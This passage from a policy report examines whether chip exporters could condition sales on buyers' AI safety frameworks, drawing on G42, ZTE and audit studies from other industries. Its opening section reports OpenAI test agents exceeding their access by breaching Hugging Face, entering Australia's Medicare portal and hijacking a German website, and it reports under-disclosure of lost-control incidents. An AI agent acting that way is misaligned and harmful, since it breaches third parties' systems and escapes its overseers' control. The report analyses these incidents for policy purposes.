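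Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after the intrusion. The company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI has its own reasons to support a rule that would also apply to its competitors, but the proposal would close the gap that kept the Hugging Face incident outside the law.

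In the second case, an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal, a government site for health statistics, in June 2026 and accessed non-public data. OpenAI reportedly learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

If OpenAI found out before 26 August, it took longer to notify Australia than the 15 days SB 53 allows for reporting a critical safety incident. Even if it found out on 31 August, it took ten days, more than three times the 72-hour limit in New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 probably didn't require a report, because the agent was in a test and nobody was hurt. Reports under SB 53 also go to California's emergency office rather than to foreign governments.

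For at least a month, from June to August, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. From August to 10 September, it knew but had not told the Australian government. A reporting deadline can shorten only the second delay, because it usually runs from when the company discovers the incident. A company that monitors its models poorly could therefore meet every deadline and still report incidents months after they happened.

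| Incident in 2026 | How OpenAI or the public learned of it | Time before the affected party knew OpenAI's role | Would a 15-day deadline from discovery have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German website that agents hijacked in May | Reuters linked it to OpenAI in September | Unclear | Only if OpenAI had discovered it earlier |
| Australian Medicare portal, June | OpenAI learned of the access in August | About ten weeks or more | Possibly, by a few weeks |
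| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face informed OpenAI | Days | No, since the victim knew first |

An exporter could draft a better rule than SB 53 with these cases in mind. The rule could define an incident by what the model did, such as entering a system without permission, and cover incidents during training and evaluation. It would need to require monitoring as well as reports, and set a deadline for notifying the affected organisation. A developer renting chips in Malaysia might attack a computer in Germany, and the victim might not find out if the report went only to the exporter.

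The exporter would also need its own copy of each report. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, and the state will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, the first by January 2027. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to report embarrassing incidents. But a foreign exporter, or the Commerce Department in Washington, could not tell from those summaries which chip buyer had lost control of its models.

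### What outsiders cannot see

The disputes over the releases above all became public because somebody noticed a mismatch between two documents or between a document and a score. Outsiders rarely notice when a company follows its framework by adding a filter, retraining a model for two weeks or abandoning an experiment. Breaches are therefore probably overrepresented among the known cases.

Publicly known cases could overstate how often companies break their frameworks, because breaches may be more likely to become public than compliance. In a hypothetical set of 100 decisions to which frameworks applied, companies follow them in 80 and breach them in 20. If outsiders learn of half the breaches but only 5% of the decisions to comply, they know of ten breaches and four cases of compliance, so about 71% of the known cases are breaches. Nobody knows the true numbers, because no public record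 shows how often a framework has applied to a decision.

Companies also choose what to publish, which can bias the public record in their favour. OpenAI announced the Astra pause itself. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but publicly disclosed only 27 of them.

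OpenAI itself reported the 80 cases, and they are not 80 separate cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, and OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. California says it cannot judge the scale of the problem because the company hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times.

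An exporter therefore cannot learn how often companies follow their frameworks by counting known breaches. To find out, it would have to ask each developer for a complete list of the occasions when its framework applied, including those when the developer decided that nothing needed to change. A developer could leave items off the list, but an omission would be a false statement to the exporter, and a single leaked email could reveal it.

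## Cases of chips and technology supplied on conditions

A false statement to an exporter has consequences for a company only if the exporter discovers it and acts. In 2018 the US Commerce Department found that ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, had made false statements and imposed a ban, but the ban lasted only about three months. More recently, the department approved a large chip purchase by G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that has also published a frontier safety framework. G42 is the closest current example of the framework condition, although no public source shows that the framework helped it get the chips.

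### G42's agreement with Microsoft

In April 2024, Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42 and to put its president, Brad Smith, on G42's board. The UAE's national security adviser oversees G42, according to the Associated Press's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024), so the deal also mattered to the US and UAE governments.

Microsoft and G42 also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, a binding contract between the two companies written in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft (2024) said the agreement would ensure that the companies developed and deployed AI responsibly and securely. In a later account of its Emirati investments, Microsoft said the companies must meet or exceed American standards for cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and customer checks.

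Microsoft's agreement with G42 covers responsible AI as well as security, so it comes closer than any American chip rule to requiring a frontier safety framework. But Microsoft's description of it includes no specific tests, so an outsider cannot tell whether G42 must evaluate models for dangerous capabilities.

Leaving enforcement to a business partner probably raises the chance of detecting a breach but lowers the chance that anyone acts on it, and both chances enter the inequality for paper compliance. A company with a seat on G42's board can learn far more about it than a licensing officer in Washington can. But Microsoft also has $1.5 billion invested in G42 and would lose money if it reported a breach and G42 lost its chips as a result.

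The White House liked Microsoft's investment because it displaced Huawei, the Chinese technology company, according to Lim (2024), *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*. Removing Huawei equipment directly served an American interest. It is also easier for an inspector to check whether a data centre contains that equipment than whether a company is keeping a promise to test its models carefully.

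### What G42's framework promised

G42 signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and published its framework on 6 February 2025, shortly before the deadline. In its announcement, G42 (2025) promised internal governance audits, an annual external review and a public transparency report. A board led by four of its own senior staff would oversee compliance and respond to incidents. If a model approached a capability threshold, G42 would add safeguards, change the model's behaviour or limit its release.

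On its website, G42 adds that it will evaluate models throughout their life cycle. It describes four levels of safeguards for released models and four levels of security for model weights. At the lowest security level, G42 sees no significant security risk and may release a model openly. The timetable on the website puts governance and basic security in the first six months, and monitoring and attack tests in the next six.

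In the announcement, G42 said it had thresholds for biological threats, cybersecurity and autonomous decision-making, but the website lists autonomy only as a potential future addition. An official enforcing the framework would need to know whether G42 had already promised to test for autonomy.

G42 also launched an X-Risks Leaderboard, a public platform that measures the risks of AI models in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. Inception, a G42 company, built its tests. The commitment was unusual because a leaderboard can expose a company to regular comparison with its rivals, while a framework published on a website may go unread.

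G42's timetable makes some of these promises easy to check. Counting from the framework's publication, the first yearly external review and transparency report were both due by February 2026. Cabral reports in *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern* that G42 planned transparency reports for both its staff and the public. An exporter could ask for both versions and compare them.

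### Whether G42's models came with the tests

Seven months after the framework was published, G42 and the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) launched K2 Think, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). MBZUAI (2025) claimed that it outperformed flagship models 20 times its size. A larger version followed in January 2026, and the public summary of that version's safety tests is the best available evidence that the framework was put into practice.

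MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) reports how often the model gave safe answers in four groups of tests. The rate was above 97% for content and public safety, for truthfulness, and for bias. It was 83% for privacy and physical safety, a result the developers labelled a "Critical" risk. The model refused 89.5% of requests to write code that exploits a security flaw. The developers also ran red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) on regional and cultural topics.

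Most of these results measure how often the model refuses harmful requests, but G42's framework is about how much help a model could give someone who got past its refusals. K2 Think V2 answered roughly one in ten exploit requests, but the refusal rate doesn't show whether those answers would have worked. The difference matters more for an open model, because anyone can download the weights and retrain it to stop refusing.

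The word "Critical" could also confuse an official searching these documents for warning signs. OpenAI uses it for the top danger level in its framework, while in MBZUAI's table it appears to be a grade for a low safety score. The developers released the model, noting that there was room for improvement.

The developers may have had good reason not to do more testing. They compare K2 Think V2 with small and medium-sized open models rather than frontier ones, and a model well below G42's thresholds would need only light testing. Their full safety report may also contain more than the summary. But an exporter would want to see why the developers placed the model below the thresholds, since a company that skipped the test without good reason could publish the same summary.

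It is also unclear whether G42's framework covers K2 Think. MBZUAI (2026) lists G42 as one of three organisations that announced K2 Think's second version, but the university's institute developed it. If the framework covers only models G42 builds, G42 could help launch a partner's model without breaking any promise. G42 may well have worked with a university for reasons unrelated to the framework, but a condition requiring a framework would need to specify whether the framework must cover jointly released models.

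Inception's models would be a fairer test, because G42 owns Inception. Inception (2025) lists three bilingual language models: Jais, Nanda and Sherkala. It is unclear whether G42 has run the framework's evaluations on new versions of them, kept the leaderboard up to date, or delivered the promised reviews and reports. There is therefore not yet enough evidence to say whether G42 follows the framework in practice or only on paper. Dated evaluation results and the first external reviewer's report would settle much of the matter, and G42 could easily publish them if it has done the work.

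### The chip approvals

On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If each chip is at least as powerful as Nvidia's B200, 35,000 of them equal about 80,000 H100s or more. At their theoretical peak, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks, so a framework condition would be meant for allocations like these.

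The Commerce Department said in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that the approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It said BIS was discussing the requirements with the companies and would monitor compliance. The statement presented the sales as a way to promote American dominance in AI and did not mention G42's safety framework.

The other public explanations are similar. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (Al Otaiba, 2025) credits engagement between the two governments and points to Emirati investment in American data centres, energy and chip manufacturing. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) treats the sale as part of a wider American policy of "Compute Diplomacy". No public source links the approval to the framework.

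Humain's approval is stronger evidence than this silence that a framework was not required. METR's December 2025 list of companies with published frameworks includes G42 but not Humain, yet both could buy the same number of chips on what Commerce described as the same terms. G42's framework may still have improved its reputation with officials, and Commerce has not published the full terms, so the comparison cannot rule out a smaller influence.

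In November 2025, G42's framework was still mostly a plan. The company was nine months into a twelve-month rollout, and its first yearly external review was not yet due. If the department had accepted the published text as enough, it would have released the chips before anyone outside G42 had to check whether the company followed the framework.

In February 2026, G42 announced a second framework, this time for chips. It said it intended to build a system to give continuous, verifiable information about where its American chips were, who controlled them and whether their use was authorised. The system would also use cryptography to track computing work across G42's clusters. G42 did not mention model evaluations. The system matches the security and reporting that Commerce had asked for much more closely than G42's safety framework does, which suggests that buyers put in place the measures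 that the exporter checks.

The evidence for that is limited. G42 tied the plan to the UAE's part in Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on economic security, and Jacob Helberg, an under secretary at the State Department, called it "a voluntary framework". The remark appears in the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, a promotional page that also says G42 is already piloting the system. Helberg's support at least shows that a company can win favor in Washington by making its chips easier to track.

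Microsoft is a clearer example of a buyer changing what it did to meet a condition. It has its own licences to ship chips to the UAE, and it says it won the first of them largely because of the "substantial work" it did to meet their security conditions. In September 2025, it received further licences, under updated safeguards, for chips equivalent to 60,400 Nvidia A100s, or about 19,000 H100s. Although Microsoft has an obvious interest in describing its compliance this way, the claim is plausible because the conditions were specific, were set before the chips were shipped and concerned systems that Microsoft ran itself.

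BIS relaxed its controls further in July 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule published in the Federal Register, lets the Emirati government and approved companies receive advanced chips without a licence. The approved companies include certain American AI companies and two based in the UAE, which the preamble does not name. Those two must reapply to stay approved if they have not become American companies by 6 April 2027. BIS also said it intended to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, another Emirati company.

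| Date | Event | Public reasons or conditions |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Microsoft invests in G42 and signs the assurance agreement | Security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI, customer checks |
| February 2025 | G42 publishes its safety framework and leaderboard | Its commitments at Seoul |
| November 2025 | Commerce approves chips for G42 and Humain | Security and reporting requirements, AI partnership agreements |
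| February 2026 | G42 announces its chip-tracking plan | Pax Silica, secure use of American chips |
| May 2026 | The Emirati ambassador confirms the first delivery of advanced Nvidia chips to the UAE | None given |
| July 2026 | BIS ends the licence requirement for approved buyers in the UAE | Defence partnership, investment, protection of technology |

The July rule would make a framework condition harder to apply in the UAE, since approved buyers no longer need a licence. BIS could instead attach the condition to its list of approved companies and remove any company that broke it. It already sets a condition for the two Emirati companies, which must change their nationality or apply again. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the UAE also reaffirmed its promise of matching investments in American AI infrastructure.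 BIS again considered more than diversion, but it looked at ownership and investment, not the safety of models.

BIS still requires other companies in the UAE to get a licence, and even approved buyers remain subject to rules on dangerous end uses and barred users. An American export control officer works in the country. These safeguards suit a government that mainly worries about losing track of its chips.

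### How Commerce caught ZTE

ZTE's case concerns export law rather than AI, but Commerce had to determine whether a company had done what it said, a question that would also arise under a framework condition. ZTE had spent years building telecommunications networks in Iran with American equipment, in breach of the US embargo, and had shipped equipment to North Korea. In early 2016, while under investigation, it formed a team of employees to destroy or alter the records. Each member had to sign a secrecy agreement that carried a penalty of 1 million yuan, about $150,000, for breaking it. ZTE also hid documents from the lawyers and forensic accountants it had hired, so the lawyers unknowingly passed false statements to the government.

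In a March 2017 settlement, ZTE agreed to penalties of about $1.19 billion. BIS suspended $300 million of this, along with a seven-year ban on receiving American exports. Both could take effect if ZTE broke the settlement's terms, which required six audit reports and truthful answers to any request for information. A court also appointed a monitor, according to Compliance Week's *The ZTE Department of Commerce monitor*.

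The company had meanwhile sent BIS two letters about staff discipline, which together covered 39 people. The first, sent in November 2016, described the punishments it had imposed or would soon impose. The second, sent in July 2017, confirmed that it had carried out the measures against nine named employees. The punishments were mainly letters of reprimand and cuts of 30% to 50% to 2016 bonuses.

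On 2 February 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked ZTE for an up-to-date report on everyone named in the letters, including their job titles, responsibilities, pay and bonuses. According to its *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*, ZTE issued the promised reprimands only about a month after the request, and all but one of the employees concerned had received their 2016 bonus. ZTE admitted the false statements through its lawyers on 6 March, more than 15 months after the first letter.

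BIS also found that ZTE had lengthened its list with people who had left well before the first letter, some as early as 2012. BIS did not treat these entries as violations, but they show how a company can make a report look thorough with items that require nothing of it. An AI developer could similarly list tests on models it had already retired.

The request worked because BIS asked for payroll records, which a company keeps to pay its staff, rather than relying on a letter about discipline written for the regulator. BIS also asked when each reprimand was sent. The reprimands existed by the time ZTE answered, so an official who had asked only for copies might have accepted them. The dates and pay records exposed the gap between what ZTE had said and what it had done.

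The Commerce Department's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018) says that ZTE disclosed the falsehood only after this request. It credits neither the monitor nor the audits, though staff discipline may have been outside the scope of both. It was also easier for BIS to determine whether ZTE had paid a bonus than it would be to determine whether a developer had tested a model hard enough.

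ZTE argued in its defence that lying would have been irrational. It asked why it would risk a $300 million fine and a ban that would "effectively destroy the Company" merely to avoid some reprimands and smaller bonuses. The inequality for paper compliance also predicts that ZTE would be honest. If disciplining the staff would have cost ZTE $3 million, an invented figure, then honesty was cheaper as long as the chance that BIS would catch and fine it was above 1%, counting only the suspended fine.

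ZTE's managers may have thought the chance of detection was even lower than that. Or perhaps nobody made the calculation, because the people who drafted the letters did not pay the bonuses. This would be the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan describe. A threat aimed at the whole company has little effect on a manager who never considers it. BIS did not need to choose between these explanations. It called ZTE's reasons "red herrings" and noted that the company had already taken similar risks throughout the investigation.

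The second explanation is more worrying for a framework condition. A developer's lawyers could send the exporter sincere accounts of its testing policy while its engineers, under pressure to release a model, tested less than the policy required. Even a huge penalty would not prevent this unless someone inside the company had the information and authority to make the accounts and the testing match.

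### Cutting off supply, and restoring it

On 15 April 2018, BIS activated the full ban on supplying ZTE, to last until March 2025. It could have collected the suspended $300 million penalty instead, but reasoned that this was unlikely to make the company truthful when the $892 million in penalties already paid had not.

American companies supplied an estimated 25% to 30% of the components in ZTE's products, including Qualcomm chips, according to JD Supra's *BIS Activates Export Denial*. In early May, ZTE announced that its major operations had stopped. Few buyers have depended so heavily on one exporting country, although a developer that needed Nvidia chips for its next training run might be nearly as dependent.

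Commerce had said the ban was unrelated to any trade dispute, but Beijing asked for its removal during trade talks, according to *Export Ban on Chinese Company to be Lifted in Light of Fine*, a summary from the law firm network IR Global. On 13 May, four weeks after the ban began, President Trump wrote that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE back into business and that he had told Commerce to get it done. He complained of "too many jobs in China lost" and, according to IR Global, also cited the harm to ZTE's American suppliers. Thompson Hine's *Department of Commerce Announces Sanctions Deal with China's ZTE* (2018) reports that he acted against the advice of law enforcement and intelligence officials.

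Commerce announced new terms in June and lifted the ban in July. ZTE paid another $1 billion, placed $400 million in escrow (held by a bank until the conditions were met), and replaced its entire board and senior leadership. It also had to retain a team of compliance coordinators for ten years (Commerce Department, 2018). BIS would choose the coordinators, who would report to it and monitor the company in real time. Commerce also suspended a new ten-year ban, which it could activate if ZTE broke the rules again.

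Although the seven-year ban ended after about three months, it forced ZTE to accept monitors it would probably never have admitted otherwise. The 2017 settlement had relied heavily on ZTE's reports about itself, while the 2018 one placed a team chosen by the exporting government inside the company. Commerce's announcement dates from before the team had done much work, so it is evidence of the team's powers rather than of better conduct at ZTE.

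The episode suggests that an exporting government's willingness to impose a ban is separate from its willingness to keep it. BIS officials imposed the ban, but the President was unwilling to keep it once it hurt American suppliers and complicated talks with Beijing. A company deciding whether to comply would care about both. If it expects its government to rescue it within months, it will weigh the cost of actually following its safety framework against a few months' lost supply and a fine, rather than against the loss of its business.

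In G42's case, the same kinds of interest existed before any breach. The UAE is a US defence partner and a large investor in the United States, and American companies are building in the UAE with G42. If G42 broke a safety promise, withholding its chips would also hurt those companies and strain relations with the UAE. Washington might still act, but officials would have to defend the decision to colleagues who had spent years securing the partnership.

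Two cases are too few to establish how often exporters back down. The United States made both the ZTE decisions and the chip approvals under Trump, and another government might behave differently. ZTE's offences involved Iran and North Korea, which gave officials unusually strong reasons to punish it. They might respond less harshly to a missed safety test that had harmed nobody. The ZTE case, like the known breaches of frameworks, is public because somebody caught the company. G42 has never publicly faced a safety condition on its chips, so its record is not evidence of how it would respond to one.

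An exporter could still copy the escrow from the ZTE settlement but demand it before delivery rather than after a breach. Taking a deposit would not stop the vendor's sales or close a data centre, so officials would have less reason to hesitate. In the earlier invented example, a developer saves $38 million by complying only on paper. If the exporter always took a $400 million deposit when it found a breach, complying fully would be cheaper once the chance of detection passed 9.5%. If the framework also required a delay costing $300 million, the exporter would need to detect about 85% of breaches. A deposit of that size would therefore deter ordinary corner-cutting but probably not the release of a dangerous model.

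## Evidence from other industries on required safety programmes

A deposit deters a company only if somebody can find out what it is doing. Researchers have studied that problem for decades in older industries, where they could sometimes compare thousands of sites using records regulators collected from both members and non-members of a safety programme.

In most of these comparisons, companies choose whether to join, and those that join may differ from the rest in ways the records do not show. This makes a programme look better than it is if it attracts careful companies and worse if it attracts careless ones. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat were able to avoid this bias by using random assignment.

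### A chemical industry programme without sanctions

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade association of the American chemical industry, created the Responsible Care safety programme in October 1989. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, partly because of the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. The association required every member to adopt the programme, so a company that wanted the benefits of membership had to accept it, much as a developer that wanted chips would have to publish a safety framework.

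King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* examines the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, whose six codes contained more than 100 management practices but no targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could have met it by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. The industry association had never expelled a member for falling short.

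King and Lenox tested the programme with the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which American factories above a certain size must report their toxic chemical emissions. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, and 160 by 1996, but these were large firms that owned about a third of the facilities.

They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the normal amount for its size:

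relative emissions = *E* − (α + β₁*s* + β₂*s*²)

Here *E* is the facility's weighted emissions and *s* is its size. The three coefficients come from a regression on all facilities in the same line of business that year. A positive result means the facility is dirtier than others like it.

The firms in the programme were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than the others. They were also dirtier than other firms in the same line of business, and they worked in dirtier lines of business. King and Lenox suggest that membership gave such firms a kind of insurance, since after an accident they could say that they had followed accepted practice. Meyer and Rowan's No Smoking sign protects an organisation in the same way.

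Members then improved slightly more slowly than non-members. Their score for relative emissions lagged by 0.045 a year, about a tenth of the usual variation between firms and years. King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about 2, which they regard as no real change. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could have reported large, real cuts and credited the programme for them.

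King and Lenox then checked whether lasting differences between firms explained the lag, by comparing each firm only with itself over time. The lag in relative emissions was no longer statistically significant. However, only the few firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996 could provide evidence of an effect in this test, and the before-and-after gap persisted under the same check. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others, or had fewer easy cuts left to make. The study is good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' improvement, and much weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

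### An environmental standard with outside auditors

The International Organization for Standardization launched ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, in 1996. To be certified, a facility must review its environmental practices, write an action plan, assign responsibilities, and plan how to correct problems. Like Responsible Care, the standard covers management and does not require specific results. A facility can keep its certificate without showing that its compliance with environmental law has improved.

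The main difference is that an outside auditor checks a certified facility at the start and every year after that. Firms may declare their own compliance instead, but the organisation encourages them to use an outside auditor. Setting up the system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, by Potoski and Prakash, studied 3,709 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution, 151 of which were certified by December 2001. It measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as breaking air pollution rules. Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the rest. But Potoski and Prakash estimate that certification reduced time out of compliance by more than 7 percentage points, or about 25 days a year.

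Nearly all of that estimate comes from their correction for self-selection. They first modelled why facilities seek certificates, using each facility's size, past violations, inspections, emissions and surroundings. Then they estimated the effect of a certificate on violations, allowing for hidden traits that might make a facility more likely both to seek one and to break the rules. Their estimate implies that, without certificates, the certified facilities would have been out of compliance about 19% of the time, 1.5 times the rate of their uncertified peers. This is possible, since facilities with middling records were more likely to get certified than those with perfect or terrible ones, but nobody observed it.

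The correction relies on assumptions that are hard to check, including that a facility's past emissions affect its later violations only by influencing whether it seeks a certificate. Potoski and Prakash defend this by noting that American air rules mostly prescribe equipment and reporting, not amounts of pollution. A heavy polluter may still have more equipment to maintain, and so more chances to break the rules. However, their result does not depend on this assumption, and several other kinds of model also linked certification to better compliance, so the direction of the effect looks more reliable than its size. Even the raw gap is uncertain, because Potoski and Prakash give 11.4% as the average for both certified facilities and the whole sample.

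### Why the two results differ

Outside audits are the obvious explanation. Potoski and Prakash conjecture that audits deter deliberate shirking, while the management system catches violations that arise from ignorance. This is untested in their account, but the managers and regulators they interviewed repeatedly mentioned the audits as a safeguard. King later reached a similar view of industry programmes in general, writing in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that the effective ones discipline members through pressure groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

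But the two studies also measured different things. King and Lenox looked at emissions, and Potoski and Prakash looked at legal compliance. Regulators can list a facility as out of compliance for breaking its permit's procedural rules as well as for polluting too much, so part of the benefit could be better paperwork, even if the factory emitted as much as before. Prakash and Potoski later concluded in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* that certified facilities also pollute less on average. That makes the paperwork explanation less likely, although the finding comes from the same two researchers.

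Companies also joined the two programmes for different reasons. Chemical companies took on Responsible Care as part of their trade association membership, while companies sought ISO 14001 for its own sake and paid for it facility by facility. A company that volunteers to spend $100,000 on an audited system probably cares more about the system than one that accepts it to get something else. A framework condition would resemble Responsible Care, because companies would adopt frameworks to get chips. The ISO result may therefore overstate what a condition would achieve, even with good auditors.

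Government enforcement mattered to both programmes. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that ISO 14001 would still work if the law behind it were weaker, and facilities that were inspected more often were more likely to seek certification. King and Lenox make a similar point about the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that the scholar Joseph Rees credits with making American nuclear plants safer. The institute twice passed its own assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that a programme like Responsible Care may need sanctions from "informed outsiders" who are independent of the industry and able to judge its performance.

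Responsible Care moved partly in that direction. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes an industry representative who said the association had replaced Responsible Care's codes with a management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King and Lenox's data stop in 1996, so their findings do not apply to the later version.

### The Gujarat audit trial

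An outside auditor is of little use if the audited company can buy a favourable report. Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit yearly audits since 1996. An audit firm visits each plant in three seasons to measure its pollution and sends the results to the state regulator. The rules look strict on paper. The regulator must recertify audit teams every two years, no team may audit more than 15 plants a year, and an auditor who files a false report can lose its certificate.

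But the plants chose and paid their auditors. Plants in the ordinary system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit this kind of audit, most of them textile factories. For two years, about half of the plants, chosen at random, followed new rules:

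- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned without warning to recheck a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the college engineers also rechecked some plants audited under the ordinary system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual emissions in both groups.

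| Result near the end of the second year | Ordinary system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just under the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| The engineers' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings that auditors reported as legal, compared with the rechecks, for all pollutants | 29 points | about 5 points |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the rechecks found 59% of plants above it. Auditors mostly reported figures slightly below the limit, which probably attract less attention than very low ones. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. This is strong evidence that the new incentives made auditors more honest, and that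 the trial didn't simply attract better ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The average also depends partly on a few plants with extreme readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reason to think the extreme readings were genuine.

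Duflo and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the regulator punishes plants. It keeps its harshest penalties for those far above the limit, so the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report. It did use these penalties, cutting off the utilities of about 10% of the plants in the year before the trial. Honest auditing probably worked because it gave useful information to officials who were already willing to act.

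The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect, but the researchers did not randomise them separately. They also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. For instance, if plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would keep getting work even with occasional rechecks.

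About 30% of the plants in the sample filed no audit, and the new rules did not change this. Some of these plants had closed or claimed that the requirement did not apply to them. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not hold in other industries or countries, but their study is the best evidence in this section on the narrower question of whether an auditor's incentives affect how truthful a report is.

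### Laws on paper and laws that work

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons programmes. It gives each country one set of ratings for technical compliance, which is whether the country has the laws and institutions that the FATF's 40 recommendations call for, and another for effectiveness, which is whether those laws and institutions achieve 11 outcomes. According to the FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*, effectiveness is the main component, and the country has to prove it to visiting assessors.

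The FATF uses the ratings directly in deciding which countries to put on its grey and black lists, according to FinIntegrity's *Understanding the FATF* (2026). When it black-lists a country, it calls on other countries to protect the financial system from that country, so a government's access to foreign finance depends partly on how well it complies.

According to CoinGeek, a trade publication, the FATF's review of its fourth round of evaluations found that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented its recommendations on paper, up from 36% in 2012. Effectiveness was only 21%. The FATF credits its evaluations with part of the rise in technical compliance. Without a 2012 figure for effectiveness, it is unclear how much practice improved over the same period.

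The newest round of FATF assessments puts more weight on practice, and its early results look similar. In December 2025, the FATF found Belgium compliant or largely compliant with 33 of the 40 recommendations but rated it "moderate", the second-lowest of four effectiveness ratings, on nine of the 11 outcomes. ACAMS's *FATF gives Belgium mixed review* (2025) describes this as the first assessment of a Western country under the new approach. Belgium did well on 83% of the recommendations but 18% of the outcomes. The scales differ, so the exact size of the gap means little, but the gap is large even though Belgium is rich and has capable officials. Weak administration explains some of the gap between Uganda's anti-corruption laws and their enforcement, but it probably explains less of Belgium's.

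Belgium's statutes alone would have earned it a good evaluation, but the FATF also required evidence of results, scored it separately, and reached a less favourable conclusion. The FATF now also gives countries a list of recommended actions with deadlines after each evaluation (FATF, 2026). The Belgian assessment took three weeks and produced a 309-page report. The FATF plans to evaluate each country every six years, down from about ten years in earlier rounds. A chip licence normally lasts four years, so it would expire before a second evaluation on that schedule.

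### Airline access to the United States

When a foreign airline applies to fly to the United States, the Transportation Department asks the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to assess whether the regulator in the airline's home country supervises airlines to international standards. FAA staff usually visit the country before rating the regulator. According to the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, a Category 1 regulator licenses and oversees airlines in line with those standards, and a Category 2 regulator does not.

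The FAA rates each country's aviation regulator rather than its individual airlines, so a careful airline in a badly supervised country is penalised along with the careless ones. O'Keefe's proposed chip club would have the same drawback for developers.

When a country drops to Category 2, its airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones. Flight Safety Foundation's *FAA Downgrades Costa Rica's IASA Rating* (2019) reported that Costa Rica's airlines came under this restriction in May 2019. By April 2025, Costa Rica was back in Category 1, while Bangladesh was in Category 2, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025). The penalty is mild enough for the FAA to use against a friendly country, but it still gives an airline that plans to grow a reason to press its government for better oversight. The Commerce Department's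 ban on ZTE was much harsher and lasted about three months.

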